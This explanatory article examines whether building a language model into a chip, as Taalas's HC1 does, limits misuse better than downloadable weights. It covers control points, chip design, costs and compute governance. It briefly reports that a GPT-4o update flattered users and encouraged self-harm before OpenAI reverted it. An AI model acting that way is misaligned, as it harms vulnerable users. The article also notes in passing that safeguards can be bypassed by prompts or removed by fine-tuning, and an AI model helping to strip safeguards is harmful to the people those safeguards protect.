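# Physical hardware as a control point: why chips cannot be copied the way model weights can

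## Model weights, chips and control points

Controls on artificial intelligence can target AI models or the computer chips that run them. A trained model is normally a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. Each chip, however, has to be made in a factory and can only be in one place at a time. In February 2026 the Toronto start-up Taalas showed a product that falls between the two, a chip with a single language model built into its circuits. This raises the question of whether a model in that form is harder to misuse than one that anyone can download.

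### What a model consists of

A language model takes in and produces text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The next token depends on the model's weights, a very long series of numbers. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, describes them as values that the model has learned during training. The weights can't be used without an architecture, the plan for how a computer multiplies and adds them, but a description of that plan is short. In one download of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the file of architectural settings is 947 bytes.

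The weights take up nearly all the rest. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion of them, and at two bytes each they come to 16 gigabytes. Unsloth's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B*, a copy of the model on the file-hosting site Hugging Face, takes up 16.1 gigabytes. Developers can shrink such a file by rounding the weights, which is called quantisation. The company Neural Magic cut the same model from 16 bits per weight to 8 in *Meta Llama 3.1 8B FP8* (2024). This roughly halved the file size, while the average score on a set of standard tests fell only from 66.47 to 65.90.

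Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gives the download size as 958.52 gigabytes, close to one byte per weight. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, or a little more than half a byte per weight. None of these files is hard to move. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the small Llama model downloads in about two minutes, Kimi K2 in a little over two hours and Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours.

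### How a general-purpose chip runs a model

A general-purpose AI chip, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), contains no model when it leaves the factory. The operator loads the weights from disk into the memory beside the processor and can then run the trained model, which engineers call inference. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases of inference. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. It then produces the answer one token at a time during decode, with each token depending on those before it.

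The chip must read the model's weights from memory again for every token of the answer, because its arithmetic circuits can hold only a small fraction of them at once. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, estimate that each byte of weights requires only about two arithmetic operations, so memory speed limits how fast the chip generates tokens, and much of the processor sits idle. Modal, a cloud-computing company, gives an example in its *GPU Glossary*. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte. A chip whose memory delivers ten terabytes per second needs a tenth of a second to read the model once, so it can generate at most ten tokens per second for a single user by this method.

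Many of the largest models avoid part of that traffic. In a mixture-of-experts model the weights fall into groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them: Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token. The next token may need different experts, though, so the whole set has to stay in memory, and the size of the model therefore decides the smallest machine that can run it. An eight-billion-weight model fits on one gaming card. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model of 671 billion weights, Yuan and Long give the smallest GPU installation as an eight-GPU server at about $350,000, though their paper makes the case for a slower, memory-heavy type of card that can hold the model for about $19,000. Desktop computers have done the job too. At 4 bits per weight, the format of *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16*, Kimi K2 needs roughly 500 gigabytes, and Willison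 passed on a developer's report of a 4-bit version running at a usable speed on two Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. (Apple has since stopped selling that configuration, because of the memory shortage of 2026.)

The weights stay fixed throughout this process, as Ma and Patterson point out, and this makes it conceivable to build them into circuits. On a GPU, an operator can also replace the weights by deleting one file and loading another, which puts a different model on the same chip.

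### Three ways of supplying a model

A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell its answers (closed-weight), publish the weights for download (open-weight), or have a factory build them into chips (hardwired). Different people have power over the model in each case.

| | Closed service | Downloadable weights | Hardwired model chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the model | The developer, short of theft | Anyone who has the file | Whoever can order more chips from the factory |
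| Who can change it | The developer, and customers within limits that the developer sets | Anyone who has the file | Nobody, as to the main weights; the operator can add small adjustments if the design allows |
| Who can watch its use | The developer | Nobody centrally; a hosting company may see its own customers | Whoever operates the chip |
| Who can withdraw it | The developer | Nobody | Whoever operates the chip; after a sale, not the maker |

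Customers of a closed service use the model through a website or an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive answers. They never have access to the weights, so the developer can check who its customers are, cut off those who break the rules, and add safeguards, meaning training and filters intended to make the model refuse harmful requests. The developer can change all of this after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one.

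A closed service gives a developer only partial control over its model. Users find prompts that get around the safeguards, and researchers have undone safeguards using the fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) that some developers sell through an API. A rival can also train another model to imitate the original's answers, a practice known as distillation, but this does not give the rival the original weights.

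A developer loses control of downloadable weights once it publishes them. Casper and colleagues count more than three million downloads a month of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have reversed that release as it reversed GPT-4o, because the copies would remain even if it took down its own page. Anyone with the file can switch off any filter that came with it, fine-tune the model to remove its trained refusals, and pass the file on. Meta asks visitors to its *Llama 3.1 8B* page to share their contact details before they download, but Unsloth hosts the same weights under its own name, so Meta's form can record only the people who come through Meta's page. Mistral AI, a French developer, released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that NTIA says was designed to avoid control by any one party.

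Licences are the usual legal way to control the use of model weights. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This may well work on firms with revenue and a legal department. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that licences guard against misuse, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence forbade.

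Use of a downloaded model can sometimes still be monitored. NTIA notes that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose owners can receive a legal demand, and Willison found seven providers already offering Kimi K3 when its weights came out. Users who run a model on their own machines go unobserved. That privacy is one of the main attractions of open weights, including for hospitals and banks. Access to the weights lets strangers remove a model's safeguards, but it also lets independent researchers study the model closely.

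The hardwired model chip is harder to classify because control over its use depends on who holds it. A finished Taalas chip runs only the model it was built for, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains, so a new model requires a new chip. Some changes are still possible. In the announcement *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, mentions an adjustable context window (the amount of text the model can take into account) and support for adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour while the main weights stay the same. He also writes that Taalas first offered the chip as a chatbot and an API service. Customers of these services never hold a chip, and Taalas can log, refuse or disconnect them just as a closed developer can. If a manufacturer instead sells the chip in a consumer device, the buyer has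 the model for as long as the device works.

### Control points, and goods that run out

A control point is a stage at which someone can observe, limit or refuse access to a technology. A closed service has one at every request, because each request passes through the developer's computers. For an open-weight model, the developer's last control point is the decision to publish, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes what a developer does before release more important. There are later control points at hosting sites and data centres, but Casper and colleagues think effective points of intervention are hard to identify when use is so scattered. A chip goes through more hands. A factory makes it, a distributor sells it, a shipper carries it over a border, and somebody installs it and supplies it with power. Each of these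 parties could in principle keep a record or refuse. The exporter may also need an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item abroad.

Whether a refusal at one of these stages achieves anything depends partly on whether the good is rival, meaning that one person's use of it takes something from another's. Chips are rival because a chip in one data centre cannot also be in another, and because users of the same chip share its capacity. In Yuan and Long's figures for DeepSeek-R1, an eight-GPU server can give about sixteen users 17 tokens per second each. With a hundred users, each gets 6, which is slower than people read. A buyer who is refused a server must therefore find one elsewhere, which leaves less capacity for others.

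A file is non-rival, so the three-millionth download of gpt-oss-120b left every earlier copy unaffected. A person who cannot get the file from one source needs only one other holder willing to share it. The weights of closed models are just as easy to copy, but their developers keep them scarce by guarding them. A single theft followed by publication would put them in the same position as weights the developer had released, which Özcan and colleagues describe as having "no undo button."

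### The claim about hardwired chips

Building a model into a chip appears to make it a physical good that cannot be copied the way model weights can. Millions of people can get an open-weight model because anyone who has it can copy it for others. *AI baked into silicon*, a 2026 essay in the Falk AI newsletter, argues that a person who wants to misuse a model on a chip must physically have such a chip, and "not just make a copy from someone who has one". The number of potential misusers would then depend on how many chips the factory had made and where they had gone.

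The same essay concedes that a hardwired chip resembles open weights in most other respects. There is no central oversight or logging of what people ask, and nobody can revoke access. If the model turns out to have a flaw or a dangerous ability, the manufacturer cannot send out a correction, so the essay stresses safety testing before a model goes into millions of chips. It does expect that removing a chip's safeguards would be harder than fine-tuning a downloaded file, though possible for someone with resources. All of this concerns chips that people own and applies much less to a chip that stays in its operator's data centre.

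The phrase "controlling AI chips" can refer to two separate questions. One concerns chips that contain a model, so that the chip and the model are a single object. The question is how far controlling who gets these chips limits who can use that model. The answer depends on factors such as how many chips exist, how much work each can do, and whether a holder can extract the weights or change what they do. This kind of control does not limit the use of any other model. A postscript to *AI baked into silicon* presents this narrowness as a selling point. In its example, a country could buy a million chips with a model suited to its language and public services, and the seller would know that the buyer could not use them to run a military model.

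The second question concerns general-purpose chips. It arises when a model's weights are already in circulation and nobody can recall them, so only the hardware needed to run them is still scarce. Restricting GPUs affects both training and inference for every model, harmless or not. It affects large models more, because a small model runs on a graphics card from a computer shop, while a very large one may need a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most existing law and most of the record on smuggling and tracking concern this second question, while the claim in the Falk AI essay concerns the first.

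## How a model is built into a chip: designs and working hardware

Every hardwired model chip starts from an ordinary weight file. Engineers round the weights to a few bits each, turn them into a pattern of transistors or wires, and send the pattern to a chip factory, which prints it in silicon. Taalas has taken one small model through all these steps. Researchers in China have designed a hardwired system for a model fifteen times that size, but so far it exists only in simulation.

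### From weight file to circuit

Designers first round the weights, because every bit of a weight takes up room on the chip. A 16-bit weight can have 65,536 values, a 4-bit weight 16 and a 3-bit weight eight. At 3 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B would shrink from 16 gigabytes to three. A GPU operator who has rounded too much can go back to the larger file, but rounding errors on a hardwired chip are permanent, so its designers have to settle on a format before manufacture.

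The next step is to give each rounded weight a physical form. One option is read-only memory (ROM), a grid in which a connection at a crossing stands for a one and a missing connection for a zero. The factory makes the connections along with the rest of the chip, and no later signal can change them. The chip still looks up each weight and multiplies by it, but the weight is stored beside the arithmetic circuits, which avoids slow reads from external memory.

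The other option is to do without stored numbers and build a separate multiplier for each weight. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, gives the example of a weight of 0.375. An ordinary multiplier has to cope with any pair of numbers, and Li puts the size of an 8-bit one at about 250 logic gates, the small switching circuits that make up digital hardware. If one of the two numbers is always 0.375, most of those gates are unnecessary, because 0.375 is a quarter plus an eighth:

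0.375 × x = x/4 + x/8

Moving a binary number's digits one place to the right halves it, just as the same move divides a decimal number by ten. A quarter of x is x shifted by two places, and an eighth is x shifted by three. Shifts need no gates, because the designer only has to connect each wire to a position further along. Only the addition needs gates, and Li counts 16 of them. Given an input of 40, the circuit adds 10 and 5 and gets 15. The number 0.375 isn't stored anywhere. Someone who could trace the wires could work it out, but Li estimates that this would take more than $50,000 of specialised equipment.

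For some other weights, subtraction reduces the number of operations. Multiplying by seven takes two additions as 4 + 2 + 1 but only one subtraction as 8 − 1. Li's design also drops every weight smaller than 1/64, along with its multiplier. This removes 15 to 25% of the weights in typical quantised models, which saves a good deal of silicon but makes another small change to the model.

Design software then arranges the circuit in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. For each layer, the factory needs at least one photomask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. A lithography machine projects the pattern onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across with a light-sensitive coating. The factory etches or fills the pattern, applies a new coating and repeats the process with the next mask. After dozens of rounds, it cuts the wafer into separate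 chips, or dies, and puts each working die into a package with electrical contacts.

The files used to make the masks contain the weights in another form, and the chip's designer, the mask maker and the factory all have to handle these files. A developer that wants to build a secret model into a chip must therefore trust several other companies with what amounts to a copy of the model.

### The HC1

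Taalas calls its first chip, the HC1, a technology demonstrator. According to Taalas, the chip holds Llama 3.1 8B on an 815 mm² die with 53 billion transistors, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC on a 6 nm process. The die is close to the largest that normal methods allow, because a lithography machine can print only about 858 mm² in one exposure.

The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes encoding a finished model's weights in the transistors themselves. The weights sit in read-only memory, and Taalas says a single transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that goes with them. The chip has 53 billion transistors for eight billion weights, which suggests a very dense scheme, with fewer than seven transistors per weight even counting those used for the rest of the chip. By comparison, SRAM, the writable memory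 normally built into processors, needs six transistors per bit, or 18 for a 3-bit weight.

Taalas had to round the model's weights heavily to reach this density. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, quotes the company's description of the model as "aggressively quantized, combining 3-bit and 6-bit parameters". heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports some loss of quality as a result. Taalas's product page gives only speeds, so it is hard to tell how much quality the HC1 loses. For comparison, Neural Magic's 8-bit version of the same model lost about half a point on its average test score. The next generation of the chip will use 4-bit weights.

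The chip's main attraction is its speed. Taalas's laboratory measured more than 17,000 tokens per second for one user, with about a thousand tokens of input and a thousand of output. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 in a test of the public demonstration, which broadly supports the company's figure. At that rate, an answer of 750 words takes well under a tenth of a second. A GPU whose memory delivers ten terabytes per second, as in Modal's example, could read the 16-gigabyte version of this model only 625 times a second. With the simple method, it could therefore generate at most 625 tokens per second for one user.

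Comparisons with other chips vary with the baseline. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), from the Chinese trade press, repeats Taalas's claim that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, which would put the H200 at about 230 tokens per second. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts the HC1 at 48 times the speed of Nvidia's GPUs and about 8.5 times the speed of the wafer-sized chip from Cerebras, another American chip company. These figures are all speeds for a single user. A GPU normally serves many users together and reads each weight once for the whole group, so its total output is much higher than its speed for any one of them. The gap in total output is probably a good deal smaller, and total output matters more for judging how much work a given number of chips can do.

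A single chip draws about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies, and Taalas lists a server at 2.5 kilowatts. At 200 watts, the HC1 would produce a million tokens in about a minute using about 3.3 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what a 10-watt light bulb uses in 20 minutes. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the full cost at about three-quarters of a cent per million tokens, compared with ten cents for the same model on Cerebras hardware. Whole racks would draw 12 to 15 kilowatts, compared with 120 to 600 for GPU racks, according to company claims in Electronics For You's *New ASIC Chip Embeds AI Models Directly Into Hardware*. They would also need no liquid cooling, so a company could install them in an ordinary server room.

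Part of the HC1 remains writable. As a language model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, which differs from one conversation to the next. The HC1 keeps this cache in SRAM, while GPUs keep it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The HC1 has no HBM, which sharply limits how much text it can handle. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 130 kilobytes of cache per token at two bytes per number. Even if all 53 billion of the HC1's transistors were used for SRAM, they would hold only about 1.1 gigabytes, enough for some 8,400 tokens. The actual limit must be much lower unless Taalas compresses the cache. The same model on a GPU can accept up to 128,000 tokens.

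The SRAM also holds LoRA adapters. One of the model's square grids of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. An adapter leaves that grid unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids. If these are 16 numbers wide, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The chip computes one result from the fixed weights and another from the adapter, then adds them.

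### A new model in two months?

Developers release new models every few months, so designing a completely new chip for each one would be too expensive. Taalas borrows its solution from the structured chips of the early 2000s, whose makers kept most layers the same for all customers and changed only some of the wiring. CBINEWS reports that two of the HC1's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next. According to Electronics For You, these are metal layers that determine the weights and the path data takes through the chip. In principle, a factory could process wafers up to those two layers in advance and finish them once the model is ready.

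Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into working silicon in about two months, Converge Digest reports. Taalas showed the HC1, which runs Llama 3.1, 19 months after Meta released that model in July 2024, so the chip isn't evidence for the claim, though much of that time presumably went into developing the technology. A better test would be the second model, a mid-sized one for reasoning tasks, which CNX Software expected on the same hardware in the second quarter of 2026. AMD's August announcement about Taalas doesn't mention it, and it doesn't appear to have launched by early December. Two months is plausible for a change of two masks, but so far the only support for that figure is Taalas's own statement.

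Models much larger than Llama 3.1 8B need several chips. For DeepSeek-R1, Taalas has published a figure of 12,000 tokens per second per user on a 30-chip system. Zuhair's *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon* presents this as something Taalas has already achieved, but The Kaitchup labels it a simulation, with an estimated cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens.

The number of chips suggests that The Kaitchup is right. Dividing 671 billion weights among 30 chips puts about 22 billion on each. The HC1 holds eight billion, so a system of HC1s would need more than 80 chips. The 22 billion per chip fits the planned second generation, HC2, which CBINEWS says is for models of around 20 billion weights. The 30 chips would all be different, each holding its own part of the model, and the owner would need all of them to run it. If two layers changed on every chip, the factory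 would need 60 new masks for each new model.

AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, which had raised about $219 million by February 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that the purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs in complete systems. Its announcement names no customer for hardwired chips and doesn't mention selling them separately. If the chips end up in large AMD servers, most are likely to be in data centres rather than in devices that people own.

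### Hardwiring a model of 120 billion weights

The cost of photomasks is the main obstacle to hardwiring a large model. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate this cost for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion 4-bit weights. A multiplier for one fixed weight, with the circuit that adds up its results, needs more than 200 transistors. At 5 nm density, the whole model would cover 176,000 mm² of silicon, or more than 200 dies of the largest possible size. Each die would need its own set of masks because it would contain different weights. Liu and colleagues estimate that a set costs about $30 million, so the masks would cost $6 billion before the factory made any chips.

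Their solution relies on a 4-bit weight having only 16 possible values. Each output of a layer in gpt-oss-120b combines 2,880 inputs, so many inputs must share the same weight. Suppose that three inputs, 2, 5 and 1, all have a weight of 3. An ordinary circuit multiplies each input by 3, then adds 6, 15 and 3 to get 24. A circuit needs fewer multipliers if it adds the inputs first, which gives 8, and then multiplies once by 3. With 16 possible weights, 16 multipliers can replace 2,880.

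The chip has a region for each of the 16 possible weight values, and a metal wire carries each input to the region for its weight. All the information about the weights is therefore in the wiring. The inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, so the circuit in each region mostly counts ones. The number of inputs a region receives depends on the weights, so the design includes spare counters (3,392 places for 2,880 inputs), enough for any mix of weights. This means the transistors can be identical on every chip, whichever part of the model it holds.

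The new layout cuts the silicon area by about 93%, to 13,232 mm² on 16 chips. It also confines the differences between chips to a few upper metal layers, where the wires are wide enough for older, cheaper lithography. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet masks, which cost five to eight times as much, but all 16 chips can share them. Each chip needs about 70 masks, 60 of which are common to all the chips, so the whole set requires about 220 masks instead of 1,120.

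According to Liu and colleagues, sharing reduces the mask cost of the first production run by 86.5%. That would lower it from $480 million, for 16 full sets at $30 million each, to about $65 million. They estimate the total one-time cost, including design, at $184 million. A later version with new weights and the same architecture would cost $44.3 million.

Nobody has made the Hardwired-Neurons chip. The researchers laid out the circuits in design software and calculated area, speed and power from the layout, which is a serious method but can miss problems that only appear in manufacture. The area estimate looks reasonable in a rough comparison with the HC1, a working chip that fits nearly ten million weights on each square millimetre. The Hardwired-Neurons design assumes about nine million, on a more advanced process.

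The speed comparison is more doubtful because its baseline is very low. Liu and colleagues say the system would generate 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times the output of an Nvidia H100 GPU, which implies that an H100 running gpt-oss-120b generates only 45 tokens per second. Yuan and Long's figures for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, work out to about 75 per GPU when an eight-GPU server has a hundred users. The cost comparison is probably more useful. Over three years, with new weights every year, the hardwired system would produce about 8.6 times as many tokens per dollar as a cluster of H100s.

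### A cartridge for a laptop

Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture is a much cheaper design for consumer devices. It uses an older 28 nm process, on which a wafer costs about $3,000, compared with $15,000 or more for the latest processes. Li compares the product to the game cartridges of the 1980s. The chip would contain only the weights and the circuits that multiply by them, and the laptop's processor would handle the key-value cache and the other parts of the computation that change with each conversation.

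This division is the main limit on its speed. The connection to the laptop could carry enough data for about 188 tokens per second, but an ordinary laptop processor would reach only 10 to 20. The chip would draw one to three watts, and the whole system would draw 7 to 12.

One of Li's results comes from an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. On it, general multipliers took up 1.81 times as much logic as fixed ones. The headline saving of 4.85 times comes from a gate-count model, which puts a general unit at 1,180 gates and a fixed one at 243. The 1,180 figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 250 gates that Li uses for a general multiplier in the example of 0.375. With the same accumulator and register as the fixed unit, that multiplier would come to 337 gates, and the saving would be only about 1.4 times. Weights like 0.375 do give large savings, but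 the savings for most weights are smaller.

The estimate of 50 times less energy per multiplication than a GPU also comes from modeling. It assumes that the GPU reads a weight from memory every time it uses it. That assumption is reasonable for a laptop with one user, but not for a busy server that reads a weight once and applies it to many requests.

Li estimates that TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, would fit on one 520 mm² die, and that Llama 2 7B, with seven billion, would need eight dies in one package. The 520 mm² estimate looks optimistic, because Li allows 0.12 square micrometres per bit, plus 40% for wiring and 15% for control circuits, which comes to about 850 mm² for 1.1 billion 4-bit weights. Leaving out the weights near zero would reduce the area somewhat, but not to 520 mm². Li also gives a more cautious estimate for Llama 2 7B that allows more room for wiring, which raises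 the total area from 3,680 to 7,885 mm².

### Weights in glass

In both of these designs, as in the HC1, digital circuits do the arithmetic. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the physics of a material instead. Its main example is a block of glass whose microscopic structure represents the weights through small variations in how strongly the glass bends light. A device would encode the input in laser pulses and send them through the block, where the light would spread and interfere with itself. At high intensity, the light would also change how the glass transmits it, which would provide the non-linear steps a neural network needs. Detectors on the far side would read the result.

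This design is attractive because it could hold very large models. Each weight would take up a volume about one wavelength of light across, so at a wavelength of one micrometre, a trillion weights would fit into a cubic centimetre. Wright and colleagues are also interested in models a million times larger, with 10^18 weights. At one byte per weight, such a model would occupy an exabyte. A computer reading it from memory at a terabit per second would need 90 days to read it once, while hardware that contains the weights would not have to read them.

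Wright and colleagues describe their figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations and have not built a device. They expect that one would need programmable electronics beside it, partly to adapt it to particular tasks and partly to correct for differences between the trained model and the manufactured block. Two blocks of glass made from the same design might not compute exactly the same function, which would be a new problem because digital chips made from the same masks do.

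Their paper also points out a limit of digital chips like the HC1. Fixing the weights removes the need to fetch them, but the key-value cache still has to stay in writable memory, and it grows with the length of the conversation. Long documents would therefore still take a lot of resources to process on a hardwired chip, even if using its weights took none.

### Specialised chips that load their weights

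Many companies make chips specifically for running language models without building a particular model into the hardware. Groq and Cerebras speed up inference by keeping the weights in SRAM on the chip, but an operator has to load them first. Liu and colleagues describe a more specialized chip, Etched's Sohu, which fixes the flow of data through a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. It can run only transformers, but its owner can choose which one.

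OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño, shows the difference. SemiAnalysis, which watched some of the laboratory tests, reports that the chip ran DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss, the last two at about 1,400 tokens per second per user. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 come from Chinese developers that compete with OpenAI. A chip that can run all three does not limit which model its holder uses, so such chips should be grouped with GPUs when assessing misuse, however specialised their circuits are.

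### The cost of making one more

Once a hardwired chip is in production, another copy is cheap. The factory already has the masks, so the customer only has to order more wafers. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the HC1. Even at $15,000 per wafer, Li's figure for the most advanced processes, the silicon for one chip would cost about $250 if every die worked. Some dies will be defective, since large dies are more likely to contain a defect, and the working ones still need packaging and testing. The HC1 costs less to package because it has no HBM and doesn't need the advanced techniques that connect HBM to a processor. Manufacturers of hardwired chips therefore don't depend on the few companies that supply HBM or advanced packaging.

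Testing should be fairly simple. The weights never change, so the manufacturer can feed each chip a fixed set of inputs and compare the outputs with the known answers.

The first copy costs more than later ones. The table shows the one-time costs of two of the designs, divided by the number of complete systems made and excluding silicon and assembly. A Hardwired-Neurons system has 16 chips. For the small version of Li's design, the one-time cost is calculated from the difference between the projected unit cost with one-time costs included ($264 at 10,000 units) and without them ($52).

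| Systems made | Hardwired-Neurons, first model ($184 million) | Hardwired-Neurons, new weights ($44.3 million) | Immutable Tensor, 1.1 billion weights (about $2.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $18.4 million | $4.43 million | $212,000 |
| 1,000 | $184,000 | $44,300 | $2,120 |
| 100,000 | $1,840 | $443 | $21 |

Li's figures are the less reliable of the two sets. The abstract gives $52 as the cost at 100,000 units or more, but the introduction gives the same cost for 10,000. The larger model would cost $165, or $377 with one-time costs spread over 10,000 units. The $212 difference is the same as for the small model, even though the larger model's eight dies would hold different weights and would presumably each need their own masks. Its true one-time cost is probably well above $2 million. If the small model needed 850 mm² instead of 520 mm², the silicon alone would cost about $50 per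 chip.

Taalas has published no comparable breakdown for the HC1, but the mask prices from Liu and colleagues allow a rough estimate. A set of 70 masks at $30 million averages about $430,000 per mask, and ordinary optical masks cost less than that. The two masks that put a new model on an existing Taalas design would therefore cost less than $900,000, not counting engineering work and any minimum order the factory requires. A well-funded company could afford that for a model it expected to use heavily.

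Someone who has a finished HC1 but not the masks can't copy it the way they could copy a file. Besides money, they would need the layout of the whole chip and a factory willing to make it. Few companies can manufacture at 6 nm, and a factory has to know at least who its customer is. Many more can manufacture at 28 nm, so a design like Li's would give its maker a wider choice of factories, though for now only for small models.

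## What possession of a chip limits: the argument and the arithmetic

The case for hardwired chips as a check on misuse rests on four premises:

1. Anyone who wants to use the model needs a chip that contains it.
2. The holder of one chip cannot make another.
3. Somebody can control how many chips exist and who receives them.
4. The fewer chips misusers have, the less harm they can do.

*AI baked into silicon* states that a misuser needs a chip and can't copy one. Its conclusion also depends on control of the chip supply and on a link between the number of chips and the amount of harm, which the paper mostly assumes.

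The premise that a holder can't copy a chip is the most reliable of the four, because copying one requires the full layout and a factory willing to make it. The other three hold for some models and harms but not for others.

### What makes hardware governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) lists four properties that make AI hardware easier to regulate than software: excludability, quantifiability, detectability and a concentrated supply chain. The paper is about general-purpose chips, mainly in large data centres. Hardwired chips have some of these properties more clearly than others.

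A resource is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. To run anything on an AI chip, a person must own one or rent time on one, and whoever has the chip can refuse access or unplug it. Even a hacker who breaks in loses access once the operator notices. Nobody can cut off access to published data or algorithms this way, which Sastry and colleagues call the "copy problem". In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip with a model hardwired into it is as excludable as a GPU, but the model itself is excludable only if outsiders can't get it anywhere else.

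Hardwired chips are more quantifiable than GPUs. An inspector can count GPUs and look up their speed without learning which models they run, and Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre doesn't identify the models inside it. An inspector who takes an inventory of HC1s learns which model they run, how many copies there are and roughly how much output they can produce.

HC1 cards are less detectable than large clusters. Sastry and colleagues mention a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. According to The Next Platform, a server with ten HC1 cards draws 2.5 kilowatts. That is about as much as an electric kettle, so neither satellite images nor electricity bills would reveal the server.

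The supply chain is concentrated for now. One company makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the HC1's 6 nm process is high-end by the standard of Sastry and colleagues, who include anything at 7 nm or below. But the HC1 needs no high-bandwidth memory, so a regulator has fewer suppliers through which to restrict the chip. *AI baked into silicon* also points out that the manufacturing methods are a few generations old, so China might be able to make such chips.

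*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because computing power largely determines how capable a model is, much as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. That comparison suits GPUs, which can train new models. Ten thousand HC1s can write far more text than one, but they can't train anything, and they still run only Llama 3.1 8B.

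### Mortal and immortal models

The idea of a model that exists only in one piece of hardware is older than the HC1. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper. On ordinary computers, the same weights can run on any suitable machine, so what the model has learned outlasts each machine. Hinton calls this knowledge immortal. A mortal model's weights are useful only on one particular device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton as saying that such a computation "dies with the hardware".

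Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains why an engineer might want to tie a model to one device. Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture so that every machine gives the same results. An analogue device could use much less power by exploiting the quirks of its own components. The model would learn to work with those quirks, so its weights would be of little use on a device with different ones. To pass on its knowledge, someone would have to train a second device to imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

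A mortal model would satisfy the first two premises, because nobody could steal a working copy as a file and a factory couldn't produce a second device that already had the same knowledge.

The HC1 isn't mortal in this sense. Its circuits are digital, so all chips made from the same masks compute the same function, and Llama's weights are stored on many disks. In a 2025 talk described on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton said that a digital model can survive the loss of all its hardware if somebody has stored the connection strengths somewhere. Llama 3.1 8B would therefore still be available for download if someone destroyed every HC1.

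The glass devices that Wright and colleagues propose come closer to being impossible to copy, since no two would be quite identical. Their paper borrows Hinton's word "mortal" for them. But the factory could use the same design to make another block that behaved much like the first.

### Using the model without holding a chip

The simplest way around the chip is to download the same model. Bajic writes that Taalas chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was openly available, which saved effort. A misuser who can't get an HC1 can run the original on a gaming card, with less rounding and more freedom to change it. The Next Platform reports that Taalas has so far concentrated on open models, but raises the possibility that OpenAI or Anthropic could order chips for theirs. The argument that chips limit misuse applies only when a developer keeps the weights secret and releases them to the public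 solely as chips.

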